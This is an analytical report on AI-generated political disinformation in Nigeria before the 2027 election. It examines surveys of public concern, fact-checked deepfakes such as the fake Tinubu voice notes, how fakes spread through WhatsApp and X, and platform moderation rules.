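In *International Opinion on Global Threats*, Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025) compare how people in 25 countries view five threats. Across those countries, the median share calling false information a major threat was higher than for any of the other four. In Nigeria, false information came fourth, 31 points behind terrorism. Only Israelis, at 43%, were less likely than Nigerians to call it a major threat. The share was 75% in Kenya and 64% in South Africa.

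In total, 89% of Nigerian respondents called the problem a major or minor threat. Counting both answers shrinks the gap with terrorism from 31 points to 9. The problem's lead over climate change is too small to mean much. Poushter and colleagues do not count Nigeria among the countries where a majority called climate change a major threat, even though 54% of respondents there did, presumably because the sample is too small to distinguish 54% from half.

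Pew's survey, a year before SBM's, asked about threats to the country and did not mention AI or an election. AI fakes might rank higher in a list of election dangers. Pew's sample was national, while SBM's was mostly urban. This and the different wording could explain part of the difference between 58% and 66.5%.

Other surveys are consistent with Pew's ranking. Personal security (64.5%) and the cost of living (57.5%) were the top priorities of CAPPA's respondents, and insecurity and economic hardship were the dominant issues for voters in SBM's tracker. Many Nigerians say they are very concerned about AI misinformation when an interviewer brings it up, but it is probably not what worries them most about the election or the country. These worries can overlap, since a voter who fears violence has good reason to fear a fake recording that could start it.

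### Reasonable worry and general distrust

There are good reasons to see the 66.5% as a sensible response to events. In March 2026, shortly before SBM's survey, a fabricated statement in which Donald Trump criticised Tinubu drew more than 500,000 views, according to Techeconomy. Tinubu had travelled to Britain just after suicide bombings in the north-eastern city of Maiduguri. Its author may not have used AI, but people who saw the statement learned how fast an invented quotation can spread. Altay and Acerbi themselves accept that fear of misinformation is justified in countries with a lot of it.

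Worrying mainly that other people will be fooled can also be rational. A voter who never falls for a fake will still be governed by whoever wins, and still be in danger if a false report sets off a riot nearby.

The 66.5% may also reflect a more general distrust. Yiaga found that people who rated the government's performance poorly were less likely to trust INEC, and most of SBM's respondents were unhappy with the country's direction. Some of them may have said they were very concerned about AI because they expect the people in power to cheat by any means available. Altay and Acerbi also cite Knuutila and colleagues (2022), who compared countries and found no link between how much people fear misinformation and how common it is. High concern is therefore poor evidence that Nigeria has an unusual number of fakes.

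Distrust can also do harm, because it can lead people to reject true information. Altay and Acerbi cite an online experiment by Van Duyn and Collier (2019), in which people who read what politicians and journalists say about fake news trusted the media less and were less likely to believe true news. They also cite Ternovski and colleagues (2022), who found that alarming accounts of deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos. These experiments tested the effect of reading warnings, not of already being worried, and Nigerians might react differently.

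Scepticism does more harm when more of what people see is true. Suppose someone becomes warier and rejects an extra tenth of everything they read, true and false alike. If 5 political posts in 100 are false, they will reject about 19 more true posts for every extra false one. If half the posts are false, as might happen in a bad WhatsApp group, they will reject one more true post for every extra false one. Altay and Acerbi's argument that alarm mostly damages trust in reliable news assumes that people mostly see reliable news, as they say people in Western democracies do. This may be less true of Nigerians who get their politics from forwarded messages.

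SBM could separate the two kinds of worry by showing respondents a mix of real and fake recordings. People whose worry makes them careful should reject more of the fakes and still accept the real ones, while people who distrust everything would reject both.

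## AI-made political content in Nigeria

SBM's argument starts from the claim that almost anyone can now make a convincing fake. Nigerian fact-checkers have exposed enough AI-made political content since 2023 to test it. The best-documented case is the fake recording of Tinubu from May 2026.

### How cloned voices and AI video are made

Developers train a voice-cloning model on thousands of hours of speech by many people, usually with transcripts. The model learns how written words correspond to sounds, and how voices differ in pitch, tone, accent and rhythm. To imitate a particular person, it needs a recording of them and some new text, which can be words the person has never said. It turns the recording into a set of numbers that describes the voice, then generates speech that fits both the numbers and the text.

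Voice cloning can work from a very short recording. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model trained on 60,000 hours of English speech that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. One campaign video would therefore be enough to clone the voice of a state assembly candidate, even though there are hours of recordings only for more prominent politicians such as a president.

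Developers train many AI video models by adding random noise to huge numbers of captioned clips and having the model recover the originals. To make a clip from a written description, the trained model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a matching clip is left. Some models can also animate a photograph, while others alter a real video so that the speaker's lips match new words.

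In early 2023, public text-to-video tools produced a few seconds of silent, visibly distorted footage. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates video with speech and sound effects. The Nigerian magazine Culture Custodian lists Veo 3 among the tools now available to anyone with a laptop and a decent internet connection. It says the cost of making a convincing lie has fallen "to near zero", but gives no prices.

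AI probably saves forgers more labour than money. Hours before the 2023 presidential vote, a recording circulated in which Atiku seemed to discuss rigging the election. According to Dubawa, analysts found that someone had pieced it together from his earlier speeches. That method requires searching through old recordings and limits the forger to words the person has already said, whereas voice cloning lets a forger make the person say anything, even in a language they barely speak. Dubawa found a clip of Tinubu addressing people in Hausa, which he doesn't speak well. The clip supports SBM's point about Nigerian languages, although Hausa speakers who know this about him would have had immediate reason to doubt it.

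Babatunde (2026), in *AI and the Rise of Synthetic Media*, argues that Nigeria has lived with propaganda for decades and that AI lets people make convincing material more cheaply and spread it further. The Nigerian cases support the claim about cost better than the claim about reach, because somebody with an audience still has to share the fake.

### The fake Tinubu voice notes

VeryDarkMan, or VDM, is the online name of Martins Vincent Otse, a Nigerian activist and social media commentator. On 26 May 2026 he posted a video on Instagram in reply to a content creator who had accused him of using black magic to manipulate the public. In it he played a clip from Tinubu's 2023 campaign, in which Tinubu promised Nigerians electricity and told them not to vote for him a second time if he failed to provide it.

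Someone then kept the opening of VDM's video and replaced the campaign clip with three fake voice notes, according to *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored 'Tinubu audio'* by the International Centre for Investigative Reporting (ICIR), a Nigerian newsroom. In the altered version, VDM tells viewers he is about to play some audio and will then ask whether people who would still support Tinubu in 2027 are "okay". He probably said this in the genuine video too, to introduce the campaign clip. If so, the forger only had to change what followed a real introduction by a well-known critic of the government.

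Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM's purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) transcribes the three notes. In the first, the voice imitating Tinubu says that he is winning the election whatever happens and that Nigerians deserve it. In the second, the voice says that Obi refused to step down for him, that he will make sure insecurity "affects people in Southeast more", and that he will keep borrowing from the World Bank. In the third, the voice says he doesn't want to end the insecurity because his party couldn't raise money for elections if he did.

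A TikTok account called Ratel TV posted the altered video on 27 May, probably after SBM's last interview, and presented the notes as a leak. Copies reached Facebook, X and WhatsApp. ICIR quotes a post by an X user who spread the video further while mocking it. He asked how anyone could think the voice was Tinubu's, falsely claimed that VDM had used the recording, and accused VDM of playing on the emotions of Igbo people, the majority in the South East.

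In a post on X the same day, Bayo Onanuga, the president's special adviser on information and strategy, called for VDM to "face the weight of the law" as the "conveyor and disseminator" of a fake. Onanuga must have posted by 27 May, because VDM said in his video reply that it was Children's Day, which Nigeria celebrates on that date. ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency* instead dates the post to 28 May.

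Onanuga correctly called the recording fake but misidentified who had shared it. According to TRT Afrika's *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026), the president's office urged Nigerians that week to "verify information before sharing". In *Onanuga Seeks Prosecution Of VDM Over Alleged Fake Tinubu Audio*, Elumoye also wrongly reported for Arise that VDM had posted the recording. TVC News' *Creator of fake Tinubu audio on state of nation arrested* repeated the claim in June, after fact-checkers had disproved it, even though the campaign clip in VDM's genuine video was TVC's own footage.

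VDM denied any connection with the recording, and his lawyers said that checking his verified accounts would have been enough to confirm this. ICIR's fact-checkers and Dubawa found the Instagram video of 26 May there and compared it with the altered one. The comparison proved that VDM had not played the voice notes, but not that the notes were fake, because an editor can also paste a genuine recording into someone else's video.

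Dubawa compared the voice in the notes with two recent speeches by Tinubu. The voice was smooth and fast, with no pauses or audible breaths, unlike Tinubu's usual speech. In the second note, a sentence about Obi broke off mid-word, and the tone and pitch then changed. Another sentence lacked a verb. Dubawa also ran all five recordings through the Hiya Deepfake Detector, which scores a recording's authenticity out of 100.

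| Recording | Authenticity score |
|---|---|
| First voice note (23 seconds) | 45 |
| Second voice note (25 seconds) | 2 |
| Third voice note (20 seconds) | 48 |
| Tinubu's Eid message, from Channels Television | 97 |
| Tinubu's speech at the APC primaries, from TVC | 77 |

All three notes scored well below both speeches, but only the second score is strong evidence of fakery by itself. The other two, 45 and 48 out of 100, are nearly inconclusive. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the speeches came from broadcasters while the notes came from a copy of a video of someone playing them, and poor sound can affect a detector. (The section on detection discusses how reliable such tools are.) A second tool rated the audio 25% authentic and reported "unnatural pauses", although Dubawa's own listeners had heard none. The case against the notes is still strong, because the broken word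 and the change of pitch are audible without any software, and it's hard to believe that a president would confess in voice notes to prolonging violence for money.

By 29 May the Ratel TV post had 211 likes, 32 comments, 21 saves and 25 shares. These are small numbers for a video the press called viral. Other copies may have done much better, and nobody can count the ones on WhatsApp. But Onanuga's accusation and the news coverage of it probably made far more Nigerians aware of the recording than this TikTok post did. Most of them would have learned at the same time that the recording existed and that it was fake.

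### The arrest

Femi Folorunsho, a content creator who investigates online material, traced the clip back from X to Facebook to TikTok and explained his method in a nearly 12-minute video. He linked the Ratel TV account to Ifechukwu Dennis, a young man in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. On 4 June, Onanuga announced that a police team had arrested Dennis, and said he was the person who "originated the fake voice".

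The police may have had less evidence than this suggests. Rubyjeana reported in *Police Arrest Suspect Over Alleged AI Voice Note Impersonating Tinubu* that investigators alleged only that the suspect had "created or distributed" the audio. VDM said the police had arrested an innocent man, and BusinessDay reported that the suspect's parents said he had spread the video but had not made it.

Folorunsho then changed his conclusion. TheNigeriaLawyer (2026) reported that Dennis had contacted him after the first investigation and shown him evidence that the clip came from a larger, anonymous page impersonating VDM. Folorunsho said this page used AI-generated content to draw people to a platform called Card Cosmic, which paid the page for referrals. He criticised the police for apparently relying on his early findings without checking them.

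Folorunsho's second account relies largely on what the suspect showed him, so it should be treated with some caution. It is consistent with what is known about the online accounts that use VDM's name. Dubawa found that another TikTok account that shared the clip had only six videos, all of VDM, and did not belong to him. In August 2024, an account with a name very similar to VDM's spread an AI-generated video of Trump. If Folorunsho is right, the best-known fake of this election may have been made by someone who wanted clicks and didn't much care who won.

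It isn't clear whether charges followed. When Onanuga announced the arrest, he said the police would issue a statement, but when TheNigeriaLawyer reported the arrest, they had not yet done so or named an offence. The public record therefore doesn't establish who cloned Tinubu's voice.

### Other fakes from 2023 to early 2026

Obi's supporters were among the first to use AI in a Nigerian presidential campaign. Before the 2023 vote, AI-made videos seemed to show Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump endorsing him. Dubawa attributes the videos mainly to enthusiasts outside the official campaign, but doesn't say how many people saw them or how fact-checkers exposed them.

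The audience for a fake can depend heavily on who shares it. Daily Trust traced a doctored video from the same campaign to a reply under one of Obi's tweets in November 2022. A repost by another user got 60 views and 17 likes. Then Charlie Boy, an entertainer and Obi supporter, posted the video and got 4,469 likes and 2,130 retweets. He later deleted the tweet.

The Benue cattle video of June 2025 was potentially more dangerous. Gunmen had just killed more than 100 people in Yelwata, a town in Benue State, where herders and farmers have long been in conflict. On 18 June, a video in the style of a news broadcast showed soldiers guarding cattle there while a presenter said the army put cows before human lives. A woman from Yelwata saw it on Facebook in Abuja and was furious, according to Dubawa. PRNigeria, a news and fact-checking outlet, established that the video was fake. It also spread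 on WhatsApp and Telegram, so there is no reliable count of viewers.

The cattle video posed a different problem for fact-checkers than the Tinubu recording. It apparently had no genuine original to find, and a generic soldier or presenter has no real voice to compare. Fact-checkers have to show that the pictures are artificial or that the event never happened, which is difficult in a place that reporters can't easily reach.

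On 10 July 2025, Obi denied ever meeting Sani Abacha, the general who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998. The same day, an account on X posted an image of the two men having tea, and a second account turned it into a video. The image had about 134,000 views and 1,500 likes by 18 July. One commenter took it as proof that Obi had lied, while some of his supporters blamed Atiku's followers without giving evidence. Dubawa and PRNigeria judged the image to be AI-generated. Someone had also circulated a picture of Tinubu having tea with Abacha in the same setting, so both pictures looked as if they came from one template.

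A fake video of Ahmad Gumi, an Islamic cleric known for urging the government to negotiate with armed gangs, showed him calling for public money to be spent on the gangs' welfare. The demand was close enough to his real views to sound plausible. Dubawa's *Six AI-generated deepfakes that deceived Nigerians in 2025* cites unnatural body movements and a voice that differed from his own as signs that it was fake. Two detection tools also flagged the video, and no credible news outlet had reported the remark.

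In January 2026 a video showed Florence Ajimobi, the widow of a former governor of Oyo State, making inflammatory remarks about the state's 2027 elections. She publicly denied making them. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Nigerian Political Figure Ahead of 2027 Elections*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, treats the video as a deepfake but has no figures on how far it spread. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the only evidence it mentions is her denial. That makes this the weakest of the cases here, because politicians sometimes disown genuine recordings. Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026) reports that Senator Adams Oshiomhole did so.

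Fraudsters also use politicians' faces. Prosecutors in Lagos charged a businessman over an alleged ₦230 million investment fraud involving an AI-cloned image of Obi, according to Arise News' *Court Remands Lagos Businessman Over N230m Forex Scam*. TheCable's *AI-edited video of Peter Obi used to advertise investment platform* describes a similar use of his face. A list of "deepfakes of Nigerian candidates" could easily include both cases, though neither was meant to win votes.

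### Fakes during the 2027 campaign

An AI-generated image of a newspaper page, which appears to date from the current campaign, attributes promises about rents to Atiku. Dubawa's *Newspaper images showing Atiku's promises on rents, AI-generated* reports that its fact-checkers did not find the promises in any credible news outlet or on his verified X account. Facebook users had already noticed that the page mistakenly showed Atiku with the logo of the People's Democratic Party, which he has left.

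Much of the other false campaign content that fact-checkers have documented since July needed no AI at all:

- In August, Facebook users shared a "one million walk" for Obi in Calabar. The march took place in 2022, according to allAfrica's *Old Video Used to Falsely Claim Supporters of Nigerian Presidential Hopeful* (2026).
- A post about a rally for Atiku in Delta State showed a crowd chanting Obi's name. It had more than 59,000 views by 4 September, but Dubawa's *Video of crowd chanting 'Obi' during PDP campaign from 2023* (2026) identified the footage as three years old.
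- In November, a supposed rally for Atiku in the South West turned out to be a concert organised by supporters of the governor of Oyo State, as Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026) reported.

A few weeks earlier, police in Abuja had said that a video of Obi addressing officers was altered footage from 2024, according to allAfrica's *FCT Police Debunk Altered Viral Video of Peter Obi, Order Investigation* (2026).

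Posting an old video with a new caption costs nothing and takes a minute. The pictures are real, so they have no signs of AI, such as an odd hand or a missing breath, for anyone to spot. AI therefore offers little advantage over the methods Nigerians already used in 2023 to exaggerate a candidate's popularity. It is much more useful for making a particular person appear to say a particular thing, as in the Tinubu recording. But even in that case, Onanuga never believed the voice was real. An ordinary video edit misled him and the broadcasters by making it look as if VDM had the voice notes.

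Fact-checkers can often show that a video is old by finding an earlier copy, so they may publish more checks of recycled footage than of AI fakes. These cases therefore don't prove that AI fakes are rarer.

### How far the fakes spread, and how many there are

Dubawa recorded audience figures for several other fakes. In one from March 2024, someone dubbed a new voice over a genuine speech so that Tinubu seemed to promise petrol at ₦100 a litre. Others showed Trump talking about Nigeria. The video with the largest recorded audience isn't about the election. Lateef (2026), in *How AI-Generated Video Was Used To Fake Bandit Attacks In Benin*, reports that a video dated 4 June 2026 claimed armed gangs had entered Benin City and surrounded Edo State. By coincidence, that was the day Onanuga announced the arrest there.

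| Fake | Platform | Recorded audience |
|---|---|---|
| Tinubu voice notes, May 2026 | TikTok (one post) | 211 likes and 25 shares in two days |
| Tinubu on petrol prices, March 2024 | X | 91,200 views in 16 months |
| Obi with Abacha, July 2025 | X | about 134,000 views in eight days |
| Trump on Nigerian oil and politics, May 2025 | TikTok | 421,500 views and 18,800 shares |
| Trump on immigration from Nigeria, undated | X | 871,000 views |
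| Armed gangs in Benin City, June 2026 | Facebook | over 2 million views and 24,000 shares |

The figures cover different periods and platforms, so only large differences are meaningful. The fakes of Nigerian candidates had much smaller recorded audiences than those of Trump or an invented attack. Two million views equal about 2% of the number of names on the voter register, and some of those views came from repeat viewers or people abroad. But the table leaves out copies on other accounts and everything on WhatsApp.

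These are also fakes that somebody chose to check. Dubawa investigated the Tinubu notes because the subject was sensitive, the clip was spreading and people had asked about it. A cloned voice of a House of Representatives candidate, sent in Igbo to a few town associations, might meet none of those conditions. People are also least likely to question the most convincing fakes, so the number exposed is probably far below the total.

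Lists of AI incidents can also overcount deceptive fakes. The OECD's database has two entries for the Tinubu recording, so a researcher who counted entries would count one fake twice. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026) repeats the false claim that VDM circulated the recording, and OECD's *Suspect Arrested for AI-Generated Fake Voice Note of Nigerian President* (2026) records the arrest. Dubawa's examples include politicians in boxing matches and comic arrests, which few viewers can have mistaken for news, and Culture Custodian thinks most Nigerian fakes so far have been obvious parodies.

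Viewers also mistake genuine videos for AI-generated ones. In one genuine video, Senate President Godswill Akpabio read out another senator's letter of resignation from the APC. Some users thought the video was AI-generated and others thought Akpabio himself had resigned, according to Dubawa's *Akpabio's rumoured resignation, WhatsApp's N14 charge… top claims fact-checked this week*.

The number of published fact-checks also can't show whether AI fakes are becoming more common, because fact-checkers look harder as an election approaches. An editor at Dubawa told Deutsche Welle, in the article carried by allAfrica, that AI-driven disinformation "is becoming commonplace". She sees more of it than almost anyone, but she was giving her impression from monitoring and offered no count. Dubawa cites a 550% global rise in deepfakes between 2019 and 2023, but the same source classes 98% of deepfakes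 as adult content, so the figure can't substitute for a count of political fakes in Nigeria.

To estimate how common AI fakes are, researchers would have to take a random sample of the political posts Nigerians see and check every one, including those nobody had doubted. This is feasible for public posts on X or Facebook but much harder for private WhatsApp groups.

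## How political claims spread on WhatsApp and other platforms

In a passage TechCabal quotes, SBM describes "an essentially uninterrupted pipeline from AI-generated content to mass belief" in the South East. A fake can convince many people only if someone posts it, others see it and pass it on, and those who receive it believe it. It can fail at any of these stages, although in private WhatsApp groups usually only users can stop it.

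### From a public post to private groups and back

Many political fakes begin as public posts. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s 2027 election may be decided by algorithms before anyone votes* (2026) describes a video on X in which Tinubu seemed to defy a threat of war from Trump, followed by an AI-made Trump mocking him. Coordinated accounts can give such a post its first audience. Gbenga Sesan, founder of the digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, said at an event in Lagos in March that troll farms operate before, during and after elections, but the article does not estimate their size.

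Next, someone downloads the video and sends it to a WhatsApp group for a family, a church or a town association, and members forward it to other groups. An algorithm chooses much of what people see on X or Facebook. On WhatsApp, a message spreads mainly because users forward it, as Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues explain in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025). They add that the most viral items are videos, images and audio that arrive without any sign of their origin. Any AI label that TikTok displayed beside the video would usually be lost too, because the label is part of the app, not the video file.

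Few people write political posts, but many share news. Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing* found that 6% of respondents in 38 countries said they had posted about politics or community affairs on social media in the past year. In the Reuters Institute's annual news survey, 63% of Nigerian respondents share news through social media, messaging or email. The survey sampled English-speaking online news users aged 18 to 50, who are richer and more urban than most Nigerians, so the national figure is probably lower.

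Finally, the claim leaves the private groups when a member posts it elsewhere, as happened when the deepfake video moved from WhatsApp to Telegram, according to Dubawa. A Financial Nigeria article cites the consultancy Bloomwit Africa as saying that stories have "often" circulated in closed channels for a day before they reach the outlets an organisation monitors, but it gives no measurements to support that estimate.

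| Stage | What a platform can do | What a fact-checker can do | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Label it, show it to fewer people or remove it | Find it by searching and publish a check | Report it or reply with a correction |
| Private chat or group | Limit forwarding and act on reports | Check copies that users send in | Refuse to forward it, report it or send it to a tipline |
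| Public WhatsApp channel | Remove the post or the channel | Follow the channel | Report it |
| Return to public posts | Look for copies of a known fake | Publish a correction people can forward | Send the correction back to the group |

### What encryption prevents

WhatsApp scrambles each message on the sender's phone, and only a key stored on the recipient's phone can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers pass on the scrambled version, so the company cannot run a deepfake detector on a voice note as it crosses those servers, or search private groups for a false quotation.

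Everyone in a private WhatsApp chat can see the AI content shared there. When a user reports a contact or a group, the app sends WhatsApp readable copies of up to five recent messages, and the company can then ban the account. A group's administrator can also delete any member's message for everyone. TechCabal's summary of SBM's argument, that AI content in private chats "cannot be detected or moderated", is therefore too strong.

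A user can also forward a suspicious message to a tipline, a number that fact-checkers run. If the fact-checkers have already checked the claim, they can reply immediately. If 50 people send in the same voice note in one morning, the fact-checkers also learn that it is spreading. But tiplines and reports both require someone to be suspicious and to know where to send the message, so a fake that flatters everyone in a group may never reach either.

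Researchers can study private messages if users volunteer them. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024) presents a tool that lets people choose which WhatsApp groups to share with researchers. The tool accepts only groups with more than five members and collects only messages that contain web links. These limits protect privacy, but they exclude voice notes and videos sent as files, the formats most relevant to AI fakes.

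Misinformation made up 26% of viral WhatsApp content in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia, according to *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024). In Colombia, 45.3% of that misinformation was political, so political misinformation made up about 5% of all viral content there. The three countries differ too much for any of these figures to be used as an estimate for Nigeria.

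WhatsApp could also do more to limit misinformation without reading messages. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) found that people in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India kept sharing false items after fact-checkers had debunked them. The paper proposed a way to flag these items while keeping the encryption. A system of this kind could give each phone a list of digital fingerprints of known fakes. The phone would check incoming pictures against the list and show a warning if one matched.

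Such a system would catch copies of a known fake but not a new one, and a forger might escape it by editing the file. It also raises a serious privacy objection, because whoever controls the list decides what every phone scans for. A government could demand that the company add a genuine but embarrassing video. Nigerians have reason to worry about this, since the authorities have detained several journalists over alleged cybercrimes, according to the Reuters Institute.

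### Forwarding limits and public channels

WhatsApp first made forwarding harder after misinformation on the app led to a series of lynchings in India that killed dozens of people, as Engadget's *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of global elections* recounts. Users can now forward a message to up to five chats at a time. If the message is already a forward, only one of those chats can be a group. After a chain of five or more forwards, the message is labeled "forwarded many times" and can go to only one chat at a time. The app stores the count inside the encrypted message, so the limits work without the company knowing what the message contains.

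Larger groups have partly offset WhatsApp's limits on forwarding. In 2018, a user could forward a message to 20 chats at once, and groups could have 256 members, so one forward could reach about 5,120 people. A user can still reach about that many by forwarding a message to five groups of 1,024. Someone who receives it and forwards it again can reach about 1,028 people at once, through one full group and four individuals. Both users can then forward the message to more chats.

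WhatsApp said in 2020 that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% after it introduced the one-chat limit. The figure covers only messages the app recognises as forwards. The forward count starts again if someone saves a video and sends it as a new file, or sends another copy downloaded from TikTok. The limits also apply to true messages, including corrections.

In 2024 the software organisation Mozilla asked WhatsApp to change its label on heavily forwarded messages to "Highly forwarded: please verify" around elections. It also asked for limits on features that send a message to hundreds of people at once, and for a prompt to "pause and reflect" before forwarding. Engadget reported that more than 16,000 people had signed Mozilla's pledge. The current label only shows that a message is popular, which some people may take as a reason to believe it.

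The owner of a public WhatsApp channel can post to any number of followers, who can't post back. Channels aren't end-to-end encrypted, so SBM's point about encryption doesn't apply to them. WhatsApp can read and remove the posts, and fact-checkers can follow a channel like anyone else. However, a follower can forward a post to a private group, where WhatsApp can no longer see it.

### How many voters WhatsApp reaches

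SBM's report puts the share of Nigerian internet users on WhatsApp at 95.1%. Bloomwit puts it at 96.5%, using data from DataReportal, a publisher of internet statistics, and a total of 109 million internet users. Bloomwit's figures imply about 105 million WhatsApp users, which is more than the number of registered voters. But many internet users are too young to vote, and many registered voters aren't online.

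Nigeria has roughly 240 million people, about half of them adults. If adults were online at the same rate as the whole population, 45%, about 44 million of the 100 million registered voters would use WhatsApp. Adults are probably online at a higher rate than children. If a quarter of internet users are under 18, about 82 million adults, or 68% of all adults, are online, and about 66 million registered voters use WhatsApp. On these assumptions, between a third and just over half of registered voters do not use WhatsApp.

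Even the lower estimate for WhatsApp could be too high. DataReportal takes its platform shares from an online survey, and people who answer online surveys tend to use the internet heavily. Its figure for Facebook, 89.2%, would mean about 97 million users. NapoleonCat's *Social media users in Nigeria* (2026), which relies on the platforms' own advertising data, counted 46.1 million in July, less than half as many. The two methods count slightly different things, and WhatsApp is probably closer to universal among people online than Facebook is. Still, a gap of about 50 million users is a good reason not to treat 95.1% or 96.5% as exact.

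Official statistics don't show how many Nigerians are online, because they count connections rather than people. MEA Tech Watch's *Nigeria’s Digital Surge* (2026) reports 151.6 million internet subscriptions in January 2026, but a person with two SIM cards can have two subscriptions. allAfrica's *Nigeria Internet Penetration Reaches 53% As Telcos Expand Networks* gives a rate of 53% for the same month. Since 151.6 million is about 63% of the population, the 53% rate must cover something narrower, probably broadband connections.

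Using WhatsApp is also different from getting political news there. In the Afrobarometer survey of 38 countries, 59% of adults said they got news from the radio at least a few times a week, 53% from television and 50% from social media. Radio was also the most accessible source for women, rural people, the poor and the less educated, many of whom SBM's interviewers probably missed. The social media figure is much higher among internet users alone. In Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026), a telephone survey in seven countries, 82% of internet users regularly got news from social media.

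People who are offline can still hear about a fake from a relative or radio presenter who saw it on WhatsApp. Because they hear only a description, their trust in that person matters more to them than the quality of the cloned voice.

### What X shows its users

*The Unseen Electorate* examines how recommendation algorithms affect what African voters see. Co-creation Hub (CcHUB), a technology innovation centre that began in Lagos, produced the study with support from the African Internet Rights Alliance. The study drew on evidence from ten countries, expert interviews and a focus group. The researchers also set up accounts on X in Nigeria, Kenya, Namibia and Uganda and tracked what the accounts received for 75 days.

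Political posts had between 2.5 and 3.6 times the "effective visibility" of other posts. Accounts that CcHUB created with no political interests still received a lot of political content. In Kenya and Namibia, they received almost as much as the political accounts did. Posts that discussed policy in detail lost between 46.8% (Kenya) and 66.8% (Uganda) of their reach.

Views were also concentrated among a small number of accounts. CcHUB measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account gets an equal share of views and close to 1 if one account gets them all. The average was about 0.78, which would result if, for example, a tenth of accounts received 88% of the views and the others split the rest equally. A fake from an unknown account would therefore usually need a repost from a much larger one to reach many people, as happened when Charlie Boy reposted the doctored video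 from Obi's 2023 campaign.

CcHUB concludes that the algorithm rewards "friction, not facts", partly because political content made up roughly three times as large a share of the negative posts in feeds as of the positive ones. But the same pattern would appear if people simply write more angrily about politics than about football or music. Comparing the recommended feed with a chronological one would help separate the algorithm's effect from users' behaviour. New accounts also have no history, so X may show them whatever is popular, and someone who has followed only football for years could see much less politics.

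The experiment covered only X and measured political content whether or not AI had a part in it. It can't explain how messages spread in private WhatsApp chats, which have no recommendation algorithm. Participants in CcHUB's focus group said private platforms are "where the real dirt matches happen". CcHUB wants trusted local groups to report problems there, with oversight that does not intrude on people's messages.

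### The platforms' rules on AI-made content

According to SBM Intelligence, moderation of AI content is "either absent or ineffective" on most platforms, especially in African markets. The large platforms do have rules that apply worldwide, including in Nigeria. The table lists the main rules published by 2025, though the companies often revise the details.

| Platform | What the person posting must do | What the company can do |
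|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | Disclose realistic AI-made video and audio, including in political adverts | Add an "AI info" label, or a more prominent one if the risk of deception is high |
| TikTok | Label realistic AI-made content; political adverts are not allowed | Remove AI content that misleads people about important public matters or falsely shows a public figure endorsing someone |
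| X | Avoid altered media that is likely to deceive people and cause harm | Label or remove it; users can also attach a correction, called a Community Note |
| YouTube | Disclose realistic altered or AI-made content | Add a label, placed on the video itself for subjects such as elections, and remove fakes that risk serious harm |

Three of the four platforms rely first on users to disclose that they used AI, which someone who clones a president's voice to deceive people won't do. The companies can also look for hidden markers that some AI tools add to their output, but a forger can choose a tool that adds none. Disclosure rules work better for satirists and campaign staff who want to comply.

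Meta also pays independent fact-checkers in many countries to rate public posts, and it shows posts rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme only in the United States.

The evidence on enforcement in Nigeria comes mostly from individual fakes, and it suggests that enforcement is weak. The Tinubu voice notes were still on TikTok two days after Ratel TV posted them. On X, the fake promise of cheap petrol kept getting views for 16 months, and the image of Obi with Abacha was still up after eight days. However, fact-checkers are less likely to record a fake that a platform removes within minutes, so these cases probably make enforcement look worse than it is.

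TikTok reports removing millions of videos in Nigeria each quarter. The figures cover every kind of violation, from nudity to fraud, so they don't show how many AI-made political fakes it catches. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Using technology during elections* includes a late 2024 report that accused platforms of devoting "minuscule resources" to moderation in Africa, along with a company's response. CcHUB argues that platforms invest least in moderating African languages, even though Africa has more languages than any other continent. Both accounts support SBM's judgement that moderation is weak, but calling it "absent" is an exaggeration.

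### What happened when people stopped receiving WhatsApp media

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Ventura and colleagues tested whether fake content convinces the people it reaches. They recruited adults through Facebook adverts, invited 1,135 who used WhatsApp daily and enrolled 773.

The researchers paid participants to switch off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio in WhatsApp and not to open any by hand. Participants still received text messages as usual. A randomly chosen group did this for about three weeks, until three days after the vote. The comparison group did it for only three days, so both groups had agreed to the same kind of task. Participants sent weekly screenshots to prove they had complied.

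Afterwards, participants saw eight headlines from the weeks before the vote, four true and four false, and said whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought it was true. Recall of the false rumours was 0.38 standard deviations lower in the three-week group than in the comparison group. If scores followed a bell curve, the middle person in the three-week group would rank at about the 35th percentile of the comparison group. Recall of true news also fell, but by less.

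The three-week group was no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Ventura and colleagues also found no change in political polarisation, meaning hostility and disagreement between the two main candidates' supporters. If seeing false rumours on WhatsApp led directly to believing them, the people who saw fewer should have believed fewer.

It may also be that people judge a rumour mainly by whether it fits their politics, or that three weeks is too short to undo years of messages. The study was also fairly small, as Ventura acknowledges. With 773 people in two equal groups, it would reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller effect on belief.

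The average also combined opposite results. Participants who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours when they stopped receiving media on the app, while those who rarely received political content became worse. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the finding needs confirmation. If it holds, WhatsApp media misleads the people who receive the most political content there, and Nigeria may have many such people.

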